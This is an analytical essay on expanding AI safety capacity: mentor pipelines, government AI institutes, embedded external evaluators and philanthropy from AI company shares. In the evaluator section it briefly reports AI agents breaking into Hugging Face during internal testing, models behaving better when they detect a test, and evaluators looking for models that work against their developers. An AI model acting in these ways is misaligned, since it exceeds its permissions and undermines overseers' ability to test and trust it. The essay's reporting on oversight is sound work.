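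If one mentor in ten leaves each year, the number of mentors almost stops growing, so retaining experienced people can help as much as a large training programme. Helping mentors use their time better has a smaller effect. According to MATS, its median mentor in the winter of 2023–24 reported accomplishing 10% more because of the programme's research managers. If that let each mentor train 3.3 people instead of three, the number of mentors would grow by about 15% a year instead of 14%.

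Kidd's figure of 25% annual growth in working researchers is higher than the rate in the first row. If mentors grew at the same rate entirely through training, each would need to train about seven people in five years. That is possible, since MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and a mentor who took one fellow in each would supervise 15 in five years. But 12 weeks is rarely enough to turn a beginner into a mentor, and a person who passes through three programmes uses three mentors' time.

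The field can also recruit mentors from other fields. If ten experienced scientists a year joined a field with 100 mentors and could soon supervise others, they would add another ten percentage points to the first year's growth. The institute for mathematicians that Coefficient funded in 2026 is an attempt at this. Because of the pivot penalty, we should expect less from scientists who move far from their old subject, but those who have run a laboratory for 20 years already know how to supervise.

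### Companies compete for the same people

AI companies can outbid nonprofits and universities for experienced researchers, so some of the new money will go to higher salaries rather than more researchers. Governments have been hiring from the same pool, as have funders that need grantmakers.

Pay is only part of what attracts safety researchers to the leading AI companies. A commenter on Kidd's post thought most of the best ones already worked there, where they were close to the most advanced systems and their work looked obviously useful. New York University's alignment research group, founded in 2022, closed in 2024, after its head, Sam Bowman, had joined Anthropic.

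A researcher who moves from a university to a company to do the same safety work still contributes to the field, and may achieve more with better models and more computing power. The field loses more if the researcher was one of the few people checking that company's claims from outside, or had students who now need another supervisor. Even then the loss is partial, because companies let some of their staff mentor trainees outside the company. MATS's mentors for summer 2027 include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

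Teichman found that companies mostly use engineers they already employ, who know the company's code, to build safety measures into their products. This enlarges the safety workforce without taking anyone from a nonprofit.

Donor funding is harder to defend when it pays for training that a company would have paid for itself. MATS offers its summer 2027 fellows a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 of computing, and free housing. When a graduate joins an AI company, the company gets a researcher whose work it has already been able to observe, largely at donors' expense. Donors have supplanted the company's own spending if it would otherwise have trained the same person, but their money was well spent if the graduate would otherwise have made a career in ordinary software.

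A few graduates also end up making AI more capable. In an earlier MATS survey of its alumni, three said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one said the job also included alignment. They are a small share of the alumni, but some critics would count each of them as a harm rather than a wasted training place.

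### Has quality held up?

MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) gives the results for four successive cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Mentors' ratings of fellows show no decline across cohorts, but they are limited evidence. The mentors changed between cohorts, rated people they had chosen themselves, and may have compared each fellow with others they had met recently. The ratings are supposed to cover four separate qualities, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation. Publication records are even less useful because the later cohorts have had less time to publish.

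People who know the programme disagree about whether its fellows have become better or worse. One critic told Kidd it was "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had become worse, and that half the fellows could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that average quality had slipped slightly, and that the fourth had more impressive people but also more very incompetent ones.

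Kidd and the critic were partly measuring different things. Kidd said mentors increasingly wanted people who could run machine learning experiments well, while the critic wanted people with good judgement about which experiments mattered. Later fellows could easily have been better at running experiments but worse at choosing them. Another commenter gave a plausible reason, which was that the early cohorts drew on the limited number of people who had thought about AI risk for years. Adler's curve of falling returns works the same way, because the most suitable people are taken first.

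A field can also produce competent work on the wrong questions. One commenter replied to Kidd that training programmes attract people to easy problems and away from hard ones, and accused MATS of dropping the mentors who worked on "real problems". The commenter later admitted giving no argument for this, and called MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered. Kidd said the complaint concerned two mentors, whom a committee of experts had considered. The worry is still reasonable, since a beginner with 12 weeks and a career to build will prefer a project that is sure to produce a paper.

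A blind comparison of fellows' projects from 2023 and 2026 would be a simple way to test some of this. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that technical skill has probably held up as the programmes grew. The evidence on judgement is mostly anecdotal.

### Can computing and AI agents replace scarce people?

MATS now spends more on a fellow's computing than on the stipend. Extra computing makes up for a shortage of people only where a lack of machines is delaying experiments. AI agents can make up for more of the shortage because they can also write the code and run the experiments, which junior researchers have usually done.

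Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with agents now building whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than juniors did, because they could see when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted bad code, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to give up on one.

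Judgement can become scarcer as AI agents speed up execution. Suppose 70% of the time on a project goes on coding and experiments, and 30% on choosing questions and checking results. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the whole project takes 37% as long, so the same team can finish 2.7 times as many. Even if agents did it instantly, the team could finish only 3.3 times as many. Its members would then be spending all their time on judgement, so adding another senior person would help far more than adding another thousand agents.

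HIV programmes got around a shortage of doctors by making treatment simple enough for nurses to provide. Safety researchers can do the same with tasks that have a clear right answer, such as reproducing a known result or running a standard test on a new model. There is no standard procedure yet for choosing a research direction. The 30% is not fixed, however. Agents may also learn to check results and propose good questions, in which case money could buy most of what the field now lacks. Teichman's interviews date from late 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the employers' descriptions of their vacancies deserve more trust than their forecasts.

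Agents could also make the shortage of mentors worse. A senior researcher who can get code from an agent in an hour has less reason to spend a year teaching a graduate to write it. If mentors took one trainee instead of three every five years, their numbers would grow by about 5% a year instead of 14%, even if nobody left. Each research group would save time by training fewer people, but the field would be short of mentors several years later, unless AI systems could do their work by then.

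## Government AI institutes and independent evaluators

Nonprofits and companies were already competing for experienced AI safety researchers when governments began hiring them too. In June 2023 the UK government put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and gave it similar freedom to make its own decisions. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

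The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, and the European Union set up its AI Office in 2024. Britain's institute grew the most smoothly of the three.

### A hundred specialists in three years

The taskforce at first measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience. After 11 weeks the total was 50 years at the frontier of AI, which its report, quoted by Computer Weekly, described as a tenfold increase in the state's capacity. Hogarth, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, soon put the total at 150 years. This measure overstates progress, because hiring a researcher who has spent ten years at Google DeepMind adds ten years to the government's total without increasing the world's.

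Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that the UK institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By the spring of 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but these figures suggest that the institute's technical staff roughly doubled each year, while technical AI safety staff worldwide grew by about 21% a year.

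In his second report, Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest part of the job. He attributed this to rising pay elsewhere and the prestige of working at a top AI company, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The institute raised pay by adding a technical allowance to civil service salaries. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, still far less than the leading companies paid. At the top of that range, the allowance made up about half the total.

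AISI built prestige by recruiting well-known researchers early, including Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield from Oxford and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who lived there. It also worked with 11 outside organisations within months of starting, so it could begin research before hiring every specialist it needed.

It is harder to find out how fast the institute spent its money, because DSIT (2026) groups AI with broadband and the media regulator in its budget plans for 2026–27. Capital spending under that heading was due to rise from £238 million to £451 million, mostly because of computing for researchers and investments in AI companies. An absorption rate calculated from these totals would reveal almost nothing about the institute.

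AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, and it gives away Inspect, the software it built for running such tests. In late 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. It has also funded outside research, including the £30 million alignment programme and £8.5 million for work on how society can withstand AI risks. Inspect is probably the best evidence of lasting capacity, since other groups can use it whatever happens to the institute. The number of models tested is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how often a test led a company to fix something.

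### The American institute loses its leaders

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops technical standards. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure, NIST's director had left, and staff feared mass layoffs. In June the Trump administration announced that it would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed spreading American AI and tracking competition with China among the centre's priorities.

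Congress was less hostile than the administration. It rejected a proposed 43% cut to NIST and gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year (Almeida, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, 2026). At $250,000 a person including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. NIST had also lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025 (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026).

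Chris Fall took over CAISI in April 2026 and resigned three months later, leaving NIST's director to oversee it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). MeriTalk noted that this was the centre's second change of leader in three months. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. If the reports were right, the order would have removed much of the tests' public value without saving any money.

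The centre survived, and by late 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI, its third name in three years. NIST was then seeking comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The centre had also carried out a joint evaluation with the British institute, so it had evidently kept some of its expertise.

### The European office has powers but few specialists

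The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, which gives it much more authority than the British institute, which depends on agreements with companies. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)).

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, but only a little over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. That month the European Commission (2026) was inviting applications for about 40 contract posts for technologists, lawyers and others, to be filled over 2027. These two hiring figures may partly overlap. Either way, many of the enforcement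 staff will arrive months after the office's enforcement powers take effect.

Recent vacancies at the EU AI Office offered $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Transformer also described rigid hiring rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. Britain's institute grew by about that much in two years, so the target looks achievable if the EU changes how it hires.

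### Money, pay rules and political support

| | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | £100 million at the start, over 100 technical staff by 2026 | $10 million for 2026 | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them in AI safety |
| Main difficulty in hiring | Competing with company pay, despite a special allowance | Job cuts at NIST and changes of leader | Pay scales and hiring rules |
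| Access to companies' models | By agreement | Mostly by agreement | Legal right since August 2026 |
| Political support | Survived a change of government in 2024 | New mission in 2025 | Permanent legal mandate |

The three institutions differ in too many ways for us to calculate how much each factor contributed. But the American centre's worst problems came from politics, since Congress was still giving it money while its leaders left and its mission changed. The European office has the most secure mandate but is still short of specialists, which suggests that pay and hiring rules matter a good deal. Britain had money, flexible pay and the Prime Minister's backing from the start. It also had Google DeepMind in London, so many of the people it wanted didn't have to move.

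More money can still buy better tests. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because a model tested with little computing power can look less dangerous than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An institute with 100 researchers but a small computing budget could therefore give false reassurance.

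### What an embedded evaluator does

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks, because companies use new models internally long before releasing them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them, so a test of the finished models would have come too late to prevent it. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

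Evaluators therefore want to work inside the companies. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). In October Anthropic went further and announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

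The first big product of this access was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, plus about fifteen interviews with staff. Repeating this one estimate every three months at four companies would take about 440 person-weeks a year, or roughly ten full-time people.

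Donors could easily afford ten salaries, but it is hard to find ten people who can interpret a company's training data, know how tests go wrong, and notice when a reassuring chart leaves something out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company. The rule is sensible, but it excludes many of the people who know most about how such a company works, unless they give up their shares.

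### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may narrow the choice of staff further. The assignments vary a lot. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

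Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most information about the terms of an assessment. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report's conclusions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its staff do not have employee-like access.

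Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right. Goodfire's work may well help make the models safer, but it will do less to inform outsiders.

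### Limits that money cannot remove

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove confidential information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research. When a House of Commons committee asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic's commercial reason for withholding the details is believable, since they could help rivals move faster too. But without those details, readers would have to trust METR's judgement even if METR doubled its staff.

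*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would bar an auditor with comparable ties. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw.

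The last objection is the most serious. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to do anything, whereas a bank examiner has legal authority. The social ties are also a weakness, though they are hard to avoid while so few people can do the work. METR has at least been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the argument inadequate. It had also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

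### Did these bodies add anything?

That review is good evidence that evaluators do more than duplicate company work. Finding a flaw in a company's reasoning is much more useful than rerunning its tests and getting the same numbers, which adds only a little confidence. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as supplementing its own. Some repetition is still useful, as it was in Covid drug trials, but it becomes wasteful when several evaluators compete for the same few days before a release and for answers from the same company engineers.

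The charge that they drew scarce experts from elsewhere is better supported. Some of the British taskforce's early recruits had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, according to the report that Computer Weekly quoted. Others had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which already specialised in AI safety. The institute's technical staff of more than 100 equals about a sixth of the estimated 600 or so technical AI safety jobs worldwide in 2025, although the definitions differ. In 2026 Irving and others left to found Resolution with Coefficient's money. Irving had moved from a company to a government to a nonprofit in under three years, and each new employer could count the move as growth.

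Still, much of this displacement was probably worthwhile. Before 2023 the British government had almost nobody who could test an advanced model, and it could not have learned how from the companies' reports. Hiring a researcher from Redwood leaves a gap there, but hiring one who had been making commercial products at Microsoft is a gain for safety. The institute is also too large to have drawn its staff mainly from the few groups that existed in 2023, so it must have trained people or brought them in from other fields. That makes it one of the better examples of a surge of funding building capacity quickly, though outsiders cannot tell how much its last £10 million achieved.

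Nonprofit evaluators would probably benefit more from wider access and stronger publication rights than from another large grant. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on a few donors, but only a law could give them access that a company cannot withdraw.

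## The expected wave of donations from AI company fortunes

AI safety groups may soon have many more donors, and a lot of them will own shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, about half its staff take part in a donation scheme, and the company has put 5% of its shares into a new fund. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Charities have received very little of this money so far.

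### Pledges, shares and gifts

| Source of money | How firm the commitment is | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Not legally binding | Sales within a year of the listing, some after about 180 days |
| Anthropic's staff, with a company match | Firm once a charity has the shares | Most can sell by mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable for giving |
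| OpenAI Foundation | It already owns its stake | Grants have begun |

The founders' pledge is the largest promise and the least certain. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. Keeping control need not stop them from giving, because a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help direct the founders' controlling block of votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

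Anthropic has already transferred 846.8 million shares to its Public Benefit Fund. However, Anthropic's board decides who gets the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The board may also add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone. The first addition would require a share price of about $124.50 on at least 90 of 120 trading days, and the board could still decline to make it.

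Anthropic matches employees' share donations three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion. Those figures assume a share price of $95, but Canelakes noted that the price had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. The table shows what the same numbers of shares would be worth at several prices.

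| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Staff pledges and match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | $105 billion | $100 billion | $168 billion |
| $87.64 | $74 billion | $70 billion | $118 billion |
| $83 | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion |
| $41.50 | $35 billion | $33 billion | $56 billion |

The three add up to about $250 billion at the offering price and about $125 billion at half that price. Such a fall is quite possible, since the estimates have risen as sharply within a year. The estimated value of the founders' pledge went from $38 billion in early 2026 to $79 billion in October and $112 billion at the listing. Bad news about AI would probably reduce the value of OpenAI's shares too, so having donors from both companies would protect a charity less than it seemed to.

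The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of the stake's value. Its giving has since sped up. The foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

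Even an announced gift may take a while to reach a working charity. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The money goes into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants over time. The first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes.

### How Ransohoff got to $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, set off much of the discussion in May 2026 with her essay *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). She valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $220 billion and all the new philanthropic assets at roughly $370 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for Anthropic's founders and staff. If donors spend 10% of the total each year, they will give away $37 billion a year. Her upper figure was $100 billion a year, which would require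 either $1 trillion in assets at the same rate or spending 27% of the $370 billion each year.

The estimate assumes that the companies keep their value and that donors honour their pledges, can sell their shares and spend the money quickly. The first assumption has held so far. The OpenAI stake at its end-of-2025 value and the Anthropic sums at $87.64 a share total about $430 billion, although this includes the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist in May.

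The spending rate is much more doubtful. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, as putting the usual rate for the ultra-wealthy at about 1.2% of assets a year. American private foundations must pay out about 5%. Vota's *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026) applies that rate to the new fortunes and gets about $17 billion a year.

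| Share of assets spent each year | From $370 billion | If valuations halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $4.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |

None of this money has to go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience" as one of three initial priorities, alongside work such as curing diseases. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will keep its safety research in-house, and gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem the new fund might address. Many of Anthropic's staff may prefer to fund malaria nets or animal welfare.

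Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, proposed estimating the donations with a funnel, in which liquidity, spending rates and choice of cause each reduce the total. If half of the $370 billion becomes available, donors spend 5% of it a year, and 5% of their spending goes to AI safety, the field gets about $460 million a year. That is less than half of what Coefficient alone expected to grant in 2026. If all of it becomes available, donors spend 10% a year, and 10% of their spending goes to AI safety, the field gets $3.7 billion a year. Both sets of assumptions are believable, so AI safety groups have very little idea how much money is coming.

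### Will the money come slowly, and is there room for it?

In July 2026 Coefficient's Alexander Berger discussed the essay with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich said that in the two earlier waves of American wealth, the rich gave 1% to 1.5% a year despite public campaigns to encourage giving. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

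Soskis nevertheless expects AI donors to move faster, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology. Reich similarly argued that people who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should give now, while there is still poverty to relieve and a dangerous transition to manage. Berger thought 10% a year was "not a crazy assumption" but warned that the early years were especially hard to predict.

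The sceptics are probably right about the next year or two. Most of the Anthropic shares will still be locked up for some of that time, and the $1 billion in grants the OpenAI Foundation has approved is only 0.6% of its stake. But $1 billion is about 24 times what the foundation gave in 2025, and the donors' beliefs give them an unusual reason to give quickly.

Critics also dispute Ransohoff's premise that the money will come faster than anyone can absorb it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that technologists are wrong to think existing charities lack the talent and speed to use it. America's 1.8 million nonprofits already handle roughly $600 billion in gifts a year, so another $37 billion would add about 6%. One article in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and another proposes a large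 programme to develop and distribute vaccines for the world's poorest people. Berger observed that the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid were about $40 billion a year, so replacing them alone would use up Ransohoff's lower figure.

GiveDirectly shows how an existing charity can prepare. It sends money to poor households by mobile phone, and it spent months looking for what could stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle was phones, which it supplies for about $15 each to recipients who lack them. A million phones would cost only about $15 million, but someone has to order and deliver them before those recipients can get any money. Pollard reported that GiveDirectly had found investment this year to build up its supply chain.

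This answer is convincing for global poverty, where a charity can often repeat its work in the next district, but much less so for AI safety. Testing AI models for sabotage requires people who take years to train, and a charity in another field, such as a food bank, cannot take on that work just because its budget doubles. Ransohoff's critics and supporters could both be right about absorptive capacity if they have different causes in mind.

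### Spend now, save, found or lobby

Donors who already have cash could spend it before the new money arrives. Berger recommended this at the July event and said Coefficient was doing it. The best opportunities available today may have plenty of funders in two years, and charities need time to grow. For example, suppose a donor thinks $1 million will do half as much good in 2028 as it would today, because richer donors will have funded the best projects by then. The donor's savings would have to double in two years to justify waiting. The argument is particularly strong for training mentors and grantmakers, because money given in 2028 would come too late for people who needed to start learning in 2026.

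If the expected donations never come, a group that doubled its staff in anticipation would face a sudden funding shortfall, as some grantees did after FTX collapsed. Jeff Kaufman, who has also argued for giving sooner, told Transformer in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that a crash would at least differ from FTX, because nobody could demand the return of gifts from legitimately earned shares. Groups could then keep the money they had already received, but might still lack the funds for next year's salaries. Early spenders should therefore prefer things that keep their value if the field stays small, such as training, over large permanent payrolls.

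Anthropic's staff will be tempted to use donor-advised funds. An engineer who gets rich at 28 may have no time to study charities, and such a fund gives the tax benefit now and lets the donor choose grants later. The gift is also irrevocable, unlike a pledge, and the fund can sell the shares before their price falls. This is good for charity when the donor is busy and might otherwise give nothing.

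Reich called these funds "a scandal", because the law sets no minimum payout and the firms that run them earn fees on money that stays invested. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% a year on average, far more than private foundations. But the average would also be 20% if one donor in five emptied an account and the other four gave nothing, and the industry doesn't publish figures for each account. Reich suggested that donors commit in advance to giving 10% or 20% a year, which would keep most of the funds' advantages.

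Founding new organisations makes most sense where no existing group does the necessary work. Berger described Coefficient's approach as similar to venture capital, where perhaps 1% of the bets produce most of the value. A donor who takes this approach should accept many failures for the chance of starting the next GiveWell, an organisation that finds cost-effective charities. The new money could supposedly pay for 100 GiveWells or 5,000 copies of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. At $37 billion a year, that is $370 million for each GiveWell and $7.4 million for each think tank. But there aren't 5,000 capable think-tank directors available to fund, and AI safety is already short of founders.

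Reich thought donors would struggle to manage all this themselves. In his experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and employ few staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He recommended giving through organisations such as Coefficient, which had about 180 staff, and told the OpenAI Foundation not to be afraid to hire. Giving through existing organisations would save new donors from building their own teams, but it would also mean the same few people decided where more of the money went.

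Individuals have a clearer advantage in politics. American private foundations cannot fund election campaigns and face strict limits on lobbying, and Anthropic has promised not to use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for either. Employees can spend their own money on both. If research groups already have generous funders and advocates for AI regulation do not, the next $1 million may well achieve more in advocacy. Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends in the field, partly because they include work Good Ventures is badly placed to fund.

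Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but groups that want to halt AI development are less likely to attract AI company money. Reich also warned that the more a rich donor tries to change public policy, the greater the danger to democracy. Berger's argument that philanthropy helps people without votes is a defence of much giving, but a weaker defence of shareholders paying to shape the rules for their own industry.

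### Should watchdogs take money from AI company staff?

AI safety groups have adopted very different rules. Transformer compared them in March 2026.

| Group | Policy on AI company money |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses companies building the most advanced AI and, for now, their employees |
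| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published policy on gifts from these companies' employees |

METR's written rule would allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who had $20 million in shares and had never dealt with METR. METR said that in practice it had generally been much stricter and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. It should write the stricter practice into the rule.

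Critics of such gifts argue that an evaluator knows a harsh report could lower the value of its donors' remaining shares, and that this could influence how it phrases its findings without any threat from a donor. Even if the staff are honest, a legislator or journalist may reasonably discount a favourable report. One online commenter warned that opponents could portray groups funded this way as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

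The company match makes the problem worse. If a longer-serving employee gives an evaluator $1 million in shares and the match goes to the same evaluator, Anthropic supplies $3 million of the $4 million total. An evaluator that kept the shares would also gain whenever Anthropic's share price rose. Anthropic does not want its outside reviewers to have a financial interest in it, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on its safety policy, noted that employees "could be a major source of donations" to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing.

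Defenders can reply that employees are separate from the company. Many joined because they worried about AI, and they often know better than outsiders which risks the companies neglect. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using the money to improve their own industry. Coefficient now provides about half the field's money, so hundreds of donors who disagree with each other could also make the field more independent. A group that refused them all might be left dependent on one funder.

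A group that refuses donations from Anthropic employees may still receive Anthropic money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and according to Pollard he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient also raises money from other donors, so a group could turn away an Anthropic employee and then receive a grant that the same employee helped fund. A large pooled fund does make it harder for any one donor to apply pressure.

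A ban on gifts makes sense for groups that mainly judge particular companies. METR and Tarbell lose some income, but their value depends mostly on being seen as impartial. A laboratory that studies how neural networks work would lose more income under a ban and get less protection from it. It could instead publish its large donors, limit the share of its budget that comes from any one company's staff, and sell donated shares immediately.

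Rules of this kind do little about the displacement of ideas. Suppose five groups do technical research, five campaign for a pause in AI development, and each has $2 million. AI company employees then give the researchers another $30 million. The campaigners' share of the money falls from 50% to 20% without anyone censoring them, and young people looking for jobs will notice that more of the vacancies are in technical research. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead have thought the group ineffective, and an outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

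Few of the new donors will think AI companies should stop, because people with that view were unlikely to join one. Employees may sincerely believe that technical research is the best use of their money, and they may be correct. Coefficient has acknowledged its large influence and asked other funders to "correct our blind spots". Anthropic's staff would be more likely to correct those blind spots if some of them gave part of their money to grantmakers they disagree with.
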